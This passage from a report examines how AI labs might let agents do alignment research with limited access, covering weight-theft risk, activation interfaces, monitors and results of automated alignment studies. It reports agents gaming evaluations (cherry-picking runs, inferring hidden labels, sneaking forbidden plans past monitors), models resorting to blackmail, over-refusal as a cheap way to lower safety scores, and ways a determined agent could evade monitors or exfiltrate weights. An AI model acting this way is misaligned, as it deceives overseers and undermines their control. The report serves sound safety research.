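The simplest way to protect a laboratory's model is to have agents study an open-weights model instead. An agent can read and alter that model's activations, compute gradients and fine-tune it, all with bounded-experiment access. Gemma Scope 2 provides trained sparse autoencoders, so the agent doesn't have to train its own, and Anthropic has released code for the Jacobian lens.

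If a model's weights are already public, an agent studying it cannot steal them. The agent could still make a harmful version of the model, for example by removing its refusals, but so could anyone else who downloads it. The laboratory mainly has to control the agent's budget, its network access and what happens to altered copies of the model.

If agents can study only open models such as Gemma, the laboratory learns less about its own model. An agent can develop a better kind of probe on Gemma, but the trained probe won't work on Claude, because the two models' activations don't mean the same thing. No study of Gemma could have found the patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that relate to being tested. Whether general findings from open models carry over to frontier models is a separate question.

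### Returning activations without the weights

A laboratory can also let agents study its own model through an interface. The agent sends text and gets back activations, feature strengths or lists of words. If it gets full activations, it can train probes, and it can train SAEs if it collects enough activations. With only feature strengths or words, it can still look for features and test hypotheses about when they appear. If the interface also accepts edits to activations, the agent can run experiments like the soccer and rugby swap.

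An agent that works through an interface can't compute gradients unless the interface provides them. It also can't study how the weights connect one part of the network to another. Anthropic studied these connections for the patterns that the Jacobian lens identifies, and found that, in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connected to them as to ordinary patterns.

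The risk of theft depends partly on how much data the interface sends out. For example, the agent might train a probe on Gemma 2 9B, whose weights occupy about 18 gigabytes, using 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each.

- An averaging probe needs one average activation per prompt, or about 72 megabytes in total.
- An attention probe needs the activation of every token, or about 36 gigabytes.
- An SAE trained on 4 billion tokens needs about 29 terabytes, some 1,600 times the size of the weights.

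A cap of 1 gigabyte on outgoing data would allow the first project and still stop an agent that got around the interface from copying the whole model. No cap could both allow the SAE project and prevent such copying, so the laboratory would have to train the SAE on its own secure machines and let the agent see only the results. The figures would be different for a frontier model, but training any SAE requires activations from a great deal of text.

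Activations are themselves sensitive, because someone with enough of them could train a model to imitate the original. Activations from users' conversations also carry information about what the users wrote, so they need the same protection as the text. An agent that can see a monitor's scores can use them to search for prompts that the monitor misses. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to do this as a test of their defences, and raised the success rate of such prompts from 20% to 26%.

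### Reading the weights without permission to train

An agent with read access to the weights can do almost all the interpretability research described here. It can compute gradients, build its own Jacobian lens, trace connections and invent methods that an interface's designers didn't foresee.

An agent without permission to train a model can't use training to test a discovery. Anthropic ran such a test with a method it calls counterfactual reflection training. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained that directly. Removing the new patterns from its activations undid most of the improvement, which is good evidence that those patterns were responsible. Such an agent could have done only the last part of this experiment, on a model someone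 else had trained.

This "read-only" access is less safe than its name suggests, because an agent that can read all the weights can copy them, and whoever receives the copy can train it however they like. A ban on training protects the laboratory's original from damage but doesn't prevent theft. An agent that fine-tunes a model through a service like Meng and colleagues', without seeing the weights, therefore poses less risk of theft than one that can read all the weights but not change them.

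A laboratory also needs to decide separately how to handle edited activations. Editing them leaves the saved model unchanged, but while the edit is in place, the model may do things its developers trained it not to do, as in the blackmail test. The laboratory would want to isolate these runs as carefully as it isolates a helpful-only model.

A laboratory could withhold the weights and have the agent submit its analysis as code, which would run beside the model and return only the results. A monitor could check the code first, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. This would let the agent use gradients and new methods, though with a delay for each one. The results would need checking too. A Jacobian lens for one layer of Gemma 2 9B is about 26 megabytes, and an automatic filter would have trouble distinguishing it from 26 megabytes of the model's weights, since both are large tables of numbers.

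## What have AI agents achieved in small, isolated alignment experiments?

Anthropic has twice given agents bounded-experiment access and a real alignment problem. In both studies, the agents planned and ran their own training experiments in a sandbox (an isolated workspace), and a separate system scored the results. Except for one test on a Claude model in each study, they worked only with models that anyone can download.

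### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first study, from April 2026, was about weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers imitate this by training a larger model on a smaller model's labels, some of which are wrong. Ideally, the larger model would do the task as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

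Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Each term is a score on the same test, and the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75.

The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the student was a Qwen model with four billion, and the task was to pick the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

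Each agent had its own sandbox, with the researchers' code for the earlier methods and tools for training and running the two models. The agents could post findings to a shared forum and exchange code with each other. The researchers removed the correct labels from the sandbox, so an agent had to send its predictions to a remote service, which returned a PGR.

The agents also had full access to the internals of both Qwen models, and some of their best methods depended on it. One method searched the student's activations for a direction that seemed to separate true from false, and used it to choose which of the teacher's labels to trust. After ordinary training, it made small random changes to the weights and kept moving them in directions that made the student's answers more consistent. This method reached 0.93, while a simpler one that trained first on the teacher's most confident labels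 and then on all of them reached 0.68. An agent that could only send data and settings to a training service could have tried something like the simpler method, but not the first one.

The 0.97 is not a fair measure of how much better the agents were than the researchers. The two researchers could have worked at most 336 hours in a week, even around the clock, and they were tuning existing methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were partly optimising for the test itself.

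The methods' results on tasks the agents hadn't worked on are a better guide. The researchers applied two of the leading methods to judging mathematics answers and computer code, adjusting only the settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* emphasized a later test, in which the best method gave no significant improvement on a production Claude model.

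### How much direction the agents needed

The researchers gave each agent in the April study a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and ended with a PGR almost three times the human one, instead of more than four times. People also chose the problem, built the datasets and wrote the scoring service, although Import AI (2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, describes proposing research directions as the only meaningful human role in the research.

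The agents did worse with more detailed guidance. When Wen and colleagues gave them a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, the agents did much worse than with vague directions. They also did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps. Without one, they tested ideas with experiments that took little compute before starting a full training run. These findings come from development runs that the researchers didn't repeat at full scale.

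The August study found no benefit from detailed human ideas either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's proposal with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. In a separate test on one fault, giving each of five agents a different human idea made their work more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

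If these results hold more widely, agents doing this kind of research benefit from a lot of freedom inside the sandbox. They must be able to choose the next experiment and drop a bad idea early. A laboratory can allow that without giving them any permissions outside the sandbox.

### Ten faults, half an hour at a time

Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. The process for each fault had six steps:

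1. Four agents survey the published methods and write a short guide to reproducing each one.
2. Five research agents start work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the results so far, picks a method, and writes a short paper describing it. The paper can't be changed once results come in.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses test data, or training text written by the research agent or a larger model. Another monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes.
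4. The approved program trains the small model on one H200 GPU for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate evaluator tests the trained model and returns scores, which the agent posts to a shared forum.
6. The agent starts again in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it has tried. The work ends after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stop improving.

In the April study, the agents had submitted predictions. Here they submitted a trained model, and the evaluator ran it on the test questions, so the agents never saw the questions.

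For each fault, the agents tried to raise their scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark b:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

Each benchmark is scored by how much of the gap a method closes between the baseline, which is the model's score before training, and a perfect score of 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on the third scores about 20%, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. If the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, the overall score is zero, so an agent can't do well by fixing one symptom and ignoring the others.

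For each fault, the table gives the best overall score that Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the August study.

| Fault | What the model does | Model trained | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
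| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
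| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The top method for each fault also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents never saw. The researchers then applied the selected methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and the improvements carried over. They also audited the trained models with Petri and found less of the bad behaviour in almost every comparison.

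The benchmarks that people chose for the agents to optimise strongly affected whether a fix carried over. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made results worse on a third (−12%). They repeated the test with three larger teams working on jailbreaks. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but almost none of the improvement carried over to the others. The agents wouldn't have discovered that they were fixing the wrong thing by using more GPU time.

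The fixes made all ten winning models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. The evaluator rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but its tests were small, so it could miss a drop of about 11 points. Chen and colleagues accept that this check only rules out a collapse in ability.

### Against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults, from 28 people who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to describe a training method in writing, under the same rules as the agents. The team then implemented each idea, trained the model three times and scored it.

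The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. The agents closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, compared with 10% for the best human idea, and 26% on sycophancy, compared with 12%. The margin was smaller on deception, where Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, although the six human proposals closed only 20% of the gap on average. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

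But the researchers had to choose every setting in advance and never saw a result, so they couldn't revise an idea that failed. The agents could try around 150 methods and learn from each one. The best of 150 noisy scores is also probably partly luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass the best human idea, so much of their advantage may have come from being allowed to run experiments. A fair test would give the researchers a GPU and the same evaluator for a couple of days.

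The unfairness is relevant to access because the human researchers were in roughly the position of an AI that can only give advice, and whose supervisors run its idea once and never report back. Some still produced good ideas, but many of the ideas needed a few rounds of correction that they never got. The study doesn't show how agents would have done under the same restriction.

### Taking permissions away

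Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy project with parts of the agents' setup removed. They compared the best scores after 150 methods.

| What the agents had | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Forum, internet and literature survey | 23.3% |
| No forum | 17.1% |
| No internet, but a survey written beforehand | 29.4% |
| Neither internet nor survey | 20.7% |

The agents that had a survey but no internet access did best. Each row in the table is a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than the gaps between rows, so this doesn't show that internet access hurts performance. But removing it caused no detectable loss. The survey and the forum seemed to matter more, though the evidence for that comes from the same four runs.

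A survey could replace the internet, perhaps because the agents mostly refined published techniques instead of inventing new ones. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. With a good guide to those techniques, the agents may have had little left to look up. A laboratory could let one group of agents write the survey with internet access but no GPUs, then give it to a second group with GPUs but no internet.

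Sharing results is harder to replace, because the agents' findings don't exist until they run the experiments. In development runs for the April study, agents did best with a full copy of everyone's findings in their own sandbox, and less well when they had to search a remote database. Both ways of sharing can stay inside the isolated system.

Limiting the kinds of training agents could use had a much larger effect. In another set of sycophancy runs, Chen and colleagues allowed only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Agents closed 4.5% of the gap when they could build any training data and 6.0% when they were restricted to existing public datasets, compared with 26.4% with no such limits. When the researchers also allowed one technique that keeps the model's answers close to those of a frozen copy of itself, the result rose to 18.7%.

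A laboratory could restrict agents to a training service that accepts only example answers, which is easier to secure than a system that runs programs written by an agent. For this fault, however, the restricted service would have lost most of the benefit. Adding one more training option to the service might have recovered about 70% of it. Each of these results comes from a single run on one small model. The restriction may matter less for larger models, since the agent that worked on an early Claude checkpoint did well even though it could only create training data.

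### Fourteen seconds of a large cluster

Chen and colleagues count 1,601 methods across the ten faults. Training each method took half an hour on one GPU, or about 800 GPU-hours in total. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs could supply that much compute in about 14 seconds.

This figure covers only the training in the main runs. Testing each model on several safety benchmarks and three capability tests may have taken as much GPU time as that training. Comparing human-chosen and agent-chosen directions took 60 runs of up to about 150 methods, which could have added up to 4,500 GPU-hours. The agents also needed chips to run on. Chen and colleagues put that cost at about $4 per agent-hour, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one idea.

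The largest omission by far is a pair of runs on bigger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each run had twelve agents working for seven days with eight H100 GPUs per agent, or about 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Together, the two runs had about forty times the GPU time of the 800-hour total. The 200,000-GPU cluster could still supply the GPU time for both in under ten minutes.

In these larger runs, the agents had to fix ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, and a Petri audit scored their models, with lower scores meaning safer behaviour. The average score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the 32-billion-parameter model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. The easiest way to lower the score further was to make the model refuse more requests. The researchers had expected this and rejected any model that refused harmless requests measurably more often than before. This check caused 69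 of the 73 rejections on the 32-billion-parameter model. One rejected model had an overall safety score more than twice that of the best accepted one.

Longer searches brought diminishing returns. In the ten main runs, the agents reached about 80% of their final score within the first quarter of the methods they tried, or after roughly 20 GPU-hours of training per fault. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents found the best method more than three days before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it. Better tests or a wider range of training techniques would probably have helped these projects more than extra compute.

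### Cheating inside the sandbox

In both studies, some agents tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. The agents in the April study exploited patterns in the datasets that revealed the answers, picked out lucky training runs, and used the scoring service to work out some of the hidden labels. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the system. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating.

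Isolation didn't prevent this because the agents need scores to do the research, and every score gives them some information about the test. The damage was to the research itself. If nobody had noticed, Anthropic might have believed it had a much better way to supervise strong models than it did.

The August study was designed to make this harder. After the runs, a monitoring system read the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, in ten it had made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it had tried to get a forbidden plan past the monitor. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the 39 methods became a reported result, and the only one to reach the top three for its fault was a lucky repeat of a method that already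 worked.

The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, because that figure counts only the cheating that the monitoring system caught, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases even though the agents were built on the same model. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called HackBench, concludes that current research agents aren't good enough at locating hacks. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

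### Problems that come with a test

Anthropic chose both problems because they were easy to score. It describes the April study's version of weak-to-strong supervision as unusually well suited to automation. In the August study, the researchers used only faults that had several existing benchmarks, then picked small models with plenty of room to improve on those benchmarks. Before accepting each benchmark, they inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers from it by hand. The agents began work after people had decided what counted as deception or sycophancy and how to measure it.

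Chen and colleagues narrowed their claim when they revised the paper, changing "Alignment Failures" in the title to "Well-characterized Alignment Failures". Agents have nothing to optimise for if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and the results may not apply to fuzzy tasks at all. The team also didn't check whether the fixes would still work after further training on other tasks, which commercial models normally go through.

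Agents might eventually build the benchmarks too. *Aligning Autoresearch* studied how people and agents build them together and found that people are still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. Benchmark design needs so little access that restrictions on agents' permissions are not what limits it.

Both studies show that agents can do some useful alignment research with bounded-experiment access, but neither included a capabilities project under the same limits, so they don't show whether the restrictions would have hindered capabilities research more. The April project is also hard to classify as alignment or capabilities research, because a method that gets accurate answers out of a model trained on unreliable labels would also be useful to a capabilities team.

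## Which alignment research needs the laboratory's own frontier models or large training runs?

Anthropic's agents worked almost entirely on small open models, but a laboratory mostly wants to fix the model it is about to release. If findings from small models also hold for that model, agents can do most of their alignment research in a sandbox. Otherwise, they will need some access to the model itself, or to training runs large enough to imitate how the laboratory made it.

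Some alignment projects need the laboratory's frontier model but very little training, while others need a long training run on a small model.

### The case for working at the frontier

Some failures appear only in capable models, and a model too weak to ever defeat a monitoring system is of little use for testing it. In 2023 Anthropic said that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same year that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Both companies make money from such models, and critics regard the argument as an excuse for building them.

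A failure too rare or minor to have a benchmark today may also become dangerous in a later, more capable model. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast such failures. It would learn from past generations how to predict the faults of one generation from what developers knew about the previous one. An agent working on this would need records of how a laboratory trained its earlier models, though not necessarily the models themselves.

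Other failures come from a laboratory's own training process. Outsiders can often observe them by querying the released model, but they can't remove part of the training data and see whether the failures disappear.

A fix also has to work on the model that people will use, and researchers need tests suited to it. Chen and colleagues say benchmarks have to be adapted to each model because tasks become easier as models become more capable.

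### The case for small models

A 2026 attempt to settle the dispute used a language model to score 477 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 on how strongly their central result depended on frontier capabilities.

For 64.4% of the contributions, the researchers used either no model or models well behind the frontier. For another 32.9%, more capable models strengthened the result, but weaker ones were enough to establish it. Only 13 contributions (2.7%) needed a frontier model. All 43 theory papers and 86.5% of interpretability papers were in the first group. The share that needed a frontier model was highest in control and monitoring, at 8.9%. It was also higher than the overall figure among the most cited quarter of all the work, at 7.3%.

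The scores are rough. The analyst checked ten by hand and agreed with five, although every disagreement was by one step on a four-point scale. Even with a scoring guide written to favour the frontier side, only 5% of a 100-paper sample fell in the top category, so the low figure doesn't depend much on the guide's wording. A bigger problem is that researchers who lack access to a frontier model don't write papers that need one, and laboratories don't publish everything they do. The analysis is good evidence that a lot of alignment research can go ahead without frontier models, but it doesn't show much about the value of the research that needs them.

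Outside researchers have made important discoveries with modest resources. Researchers using the Center for AI Safety's cluster found an automatic way to bypass the guardrails of GPT-4 and other systems. In another project, researchers almost eliminated the refusals of Meta's Llama 2 with a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning.

Open models can also show failures that people associate with frontier models. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of whether AI agents would resort to blackmail, the open-weights model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79% of trials of the main scenario. Researchers could therefore study the behaviour without access to Claude, but they couldn't find out why Claude resorted to blackmail.

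### A method that didn't carry over

Wen and colleagues tested whether a method that their agents had developed on a four-billion-parameter model would work on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure. The method corrects the weak teacher's labels before the strong model learns from them:

1. Ask the strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
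2. Estimate how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples.
3. Use Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the strong model's leaning.
4. Train the strong model on the corrected labels, then use its new answers to correct them again.

The best version improved Sonnet 4's score by 0.5 points, which was too little to distinguish from noise. On Anthropic's production data, the untrained model showed almost no preference between the two replies, so the method had little information for correcting the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the question badly, because they only let the model answer "A" or "B". It might have shown clearer preferences if it had reasoned first.

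It's unclear whether this method was the best one the agents found. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the top ideas. It had recovered 0.78 of the performance gap on the small models, while the best result was 0.97, from a method that may never have been tried on Claude.

The failed transfer shows how a method can depend on a feature of the setup in which agents developed it, in this case a student model with clear preferences of its own. A single failure doesn't show that methods from small models generally fail on large ones. Anthropic suggests letting agents test their ideas on several datasets and domains while they work, which would catch some of these problems inside the sandbox, but not those that only occur with production models or data.

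### Sixty hours on a Claude checkpoint

In August, Chen and colleagues avoided the problem of transfer by having an agent, Claude Sonnet 5, work directly on a production model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had been through some initial training with alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training.

The agent had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, as measured by Petri audits. The researchers rejected any solution that made one of the ten significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware of being tested.

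In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. For comparison, the published recipe for Tülu 3, an open model, used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

The agent had only narrow access to a frontier model, because it could supply training data but not change the training method. Chen and colleagues set this limit to keep each attempt cheap and fast.

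Anthropic describes the winning solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The comparison favours the agent because it only had to improve ten measured behaviours, while production training also has to cover many that the study didn't measure, such as political bias.

The 65% figure also probably makes the result look somewhat better than it is. The agent optimised the Petri score itself, whereas in the small-model experiments Petri was an independent check on methods that agents had optimised for other tests. The reported result is also the best of more than 50 attempts. As with the small models, the researchers didn't test the result after further training.

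Chen and colleagues present the experiment as a step towards having current models align stronger successors. But Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than its target, with 156 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index against 158, so the result provides little evidence about aligning a system far more capable than the agent. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, that model didn't advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model.

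The April and August tests also measured different things. In April, researchers took a finished method from a small model and applied it to a large one. In August, the agent searched for a solution on the large model from the start, so its success isn't evidence that discoveries made in a sandbox will work on a frontier model. The best evidence that they will is still the transfer of the August fixes to open models up to 4.7 times as large, though those models are also small. If the two Claude tests are typical, a laboratory would gain more from letting agents write data for its real model than from having them perfect a method on a small one, but these are only two tests, on different problems.

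### Tracing a fault to production training

The blackmail problem in Claude 4 shows why some alignment research needs more than a copy of the finished model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause. The company's behavioural training might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, or training for other purposes might have generalised badly. Safety training might also have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about how AIs behave in stories.

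The team concluded that the blackmail was largely due to a gap in Claude 4's safety training. Almost all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail occurred when the model was acting as an agent with tools. To reach this conclusion, the team needed to know what the production training contained, and to train production models on different data and compare the results.

The training was small. In one series of experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved when tempted in three scenarios.

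| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice dataset is the most interesting because it doesn't resemble the test. In it, the user faces the dilemma and the AI gives good advice. Training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that imitated the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on imitations of the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. Yet it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data, which researchers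 would have missed if they had looked only at the blackmail score.

An agent could have run most of these experiments by writing data for a fine-tuning service, as Sonnet 5 did. To find the cause, it would have needed wider permissions, including access to records of the production training data. For the reinforcement-learning experiments, it would also have needed access to the production environments (the simulated tasks on which the model practises).

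Those experiments tested whether early alignment training survives reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku class and trained each in environments designed to make it less harmful. The versions that had already been trained on documents about the behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude were better aligned than the others at the start and remained so.

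Alignment would be harder to preserve during reinforcement learning that rewards something else, such as passing software tests by any available means. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards in environments that encourage this. Researchers can study the general problem with a small open model, but to find out which of a laboratory's own environments lead to bad habits, they have to train a model on those environments.

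Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, although Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how the techniques scale. The company usually finds a fix in small experiments, applies it to a large run it had already planned, and watches for unexpected effects. The large run also tests the fix, but it isn't a controlled experiment because many other things change between models.

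Some developers separate alignment training from capabilities training more sharply. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training two copies of a pre-trained model, one with large-scale reinforcement learning and the other on data about the principles the model should follow. The developer then used both copies as teachers for the final model. An agent could work on the copy trained on principles without access to the capabilities run, but someone would still have to check how much of the safety training the final model had kept.

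### Changing what a model learns first

A model first learns about how AI systems behave during pre-training, and several recent studies have tried to change what it learns. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about aligned AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The effects weakened after post-training but didn't disappear.

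The most common approach is to remove harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), researchers had two language models grade samples of text on five levels of risk. They used the grades to build two kinds of classifier fast enough to filter a pre-training collection, and gave each document the more cautious of the two scores. An agent could do this work without access to a frontier model if it could read the data and run a classifier.

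Filtering out unsafe training data may not be enough. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that a model also needs to learn how to respond to unsafe material, and proposes inserting reflections on safety at regular intervals throughout the training text. Testing such an idea properly requires training a model from scratch. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers did this with a 1.4-billion-parameter model by resetting its weights, and others in which they took the shortcut of continuing to train the existing model.

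*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests when a model should see such reflections. Some models saw them throughout pre-training, some only in its final stage, and some in both. Others saw none, or learned from a filtered collection. The larger models had three billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens.

A standard approximation gives the amount of computation, C, from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

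C ≈ 6·N·D

Training a model with three billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10²¹ operations, or about 6,300 GPU-hours on H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed. The Center for AI Safety's cluster had 256 of the older A100 chips in September 2025 and could have done one such run in a little over three days.

Epoch AI's estimate implies that training GPT-4.5 took at least 86 million GPU-hours, nearly 14,000 times as much. The largest of Chen and colleagues' experiments on open models used about 16,000 GPU-hours, also thousands of times less than GPT-4.5. Josh You said in 2025 that he knew of no safety experiment approaching the scale of frontier training, and the published work is still consistent with that. Alignment methods are now used at that scale only as part of production runs, as in Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5.

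An agent could therefore study pre-training with bounded-experiment access and a larger budget than Chen and colleagues' agents usually had. But it couldn't learn whether the findings hold for a frontier model, which has far more parameters and goes through much heavier post-training. To find out, somebody has to change the training data for the next frontier model, and a mistake could be very expensive.

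Researchers may be able to approximate pre-training experiments with less compute. Kutasov and colleagues took the pre-trained version of a Claude model and trained it further on documents that resembled pre-training text. Just 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs significantly reduced misbehaviour. A larger collection that included documents about Claude's intended character reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. If late additions work about as well as early ones, researchers can test most ideas about pre-training data without repeating pre-training. They can check whether late additions work that well on small models, using experiments like *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*.

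### Failures that take days to appear

Harder failures may show up only in tasks that take days, and perhaps only occasionally. Each experiment would then take far longer than Chen and colleagues' half-hour training runs. The team worries that alignment research will therefore fall behind capabilities research, where they expect feedback to remain easier to get.

If a failure appears in 1% of three-day runs, researchers would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid for an agent, those runs would cost about $86,000. Showing reliably that a fix had reduced the failure rate from 2% to 1% would take many more runs, about 2,300 with the fix and 2,300 without it.

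Running the tests in parallel saves time, but each new idea still takes at least three days to test. An agent that tries 150 ideas one after another would need about three days if each test took half an hour, and well over a year if each test took three days.

Most of this computation is used to run the model, so a laboratory could let an agent study such failures without letting it train anything. As in other audits, the model under test would need more freedom than the agent studying it. The model under test would also probably have to be close to the frontier to be able to work for days.

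Chen and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the number of long runs. Researchers could train a model to predict which fixes will work, stop unpromising experiments early, or look for quick tests that predict the results of long runs. They would still need some long runs to check the predictions.

### The smallest setup for each kind of work

The table lists the smallest setup that seems sufficient for each kind of alignment research, judging by the experiments so far. The entries for full-scale pre-training and tasks that take days are estimates, because no published study has tested agents on either.

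| Kind of work | Smallest sufficient model | Training needed | Access the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions, threat models and theory | None | None | Advice-only |
| Auditing a model's behaviour | The model being audited | Usually none | Bounded-experiment, with queries only |
| Developing interpretability methods | An open model with a few billion parameters | From almost none to about 15% of the model's original training compute | Bounded-experiment |
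| Interpreting the laboratory's own model | That model | Little or none | Frontier-model, to read internals |
| Developing fixes for well-understood faults | An open model with 2–7 billion parameters | About 30 minutes on one GPU per method | Bounded-experiment |
| Fixing those faults in a production model | A checkpoint of that model | A few thousand examples per attempt | Frontier-model, limited to supplying data |
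| Tracing a fault to production training | A production model or its pre-trained version | Millions of tokens, sometimes with reinforcement learning | Frontier-model, plus production data and environments |
| Comparing kinds of pre-training data | A new model with 1–7 billion parameters | Up to hundreds of billions of tokens | Bounded-experiment, with a larger budget |
| Confirming a pre-training change at full scale | The next frontier model | A full production run | Advice-only if people make the change, broad cluster authority if the agent does |
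| Finding failures in days-long tasks | A model that can work for days | None, but hundreds of long test runs | Bounded-experiment, with the tested model isolated |

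## Could a laboratory speed up safety research without giving agents broad authority?

Even when alignment research needs the laboratory's own models or production data, a person can decide which jobs go ahead. AI companies have started taking permissions away from their agents, mainly for security reasons that apply to every kind of research.

### What agents inside the companies could do

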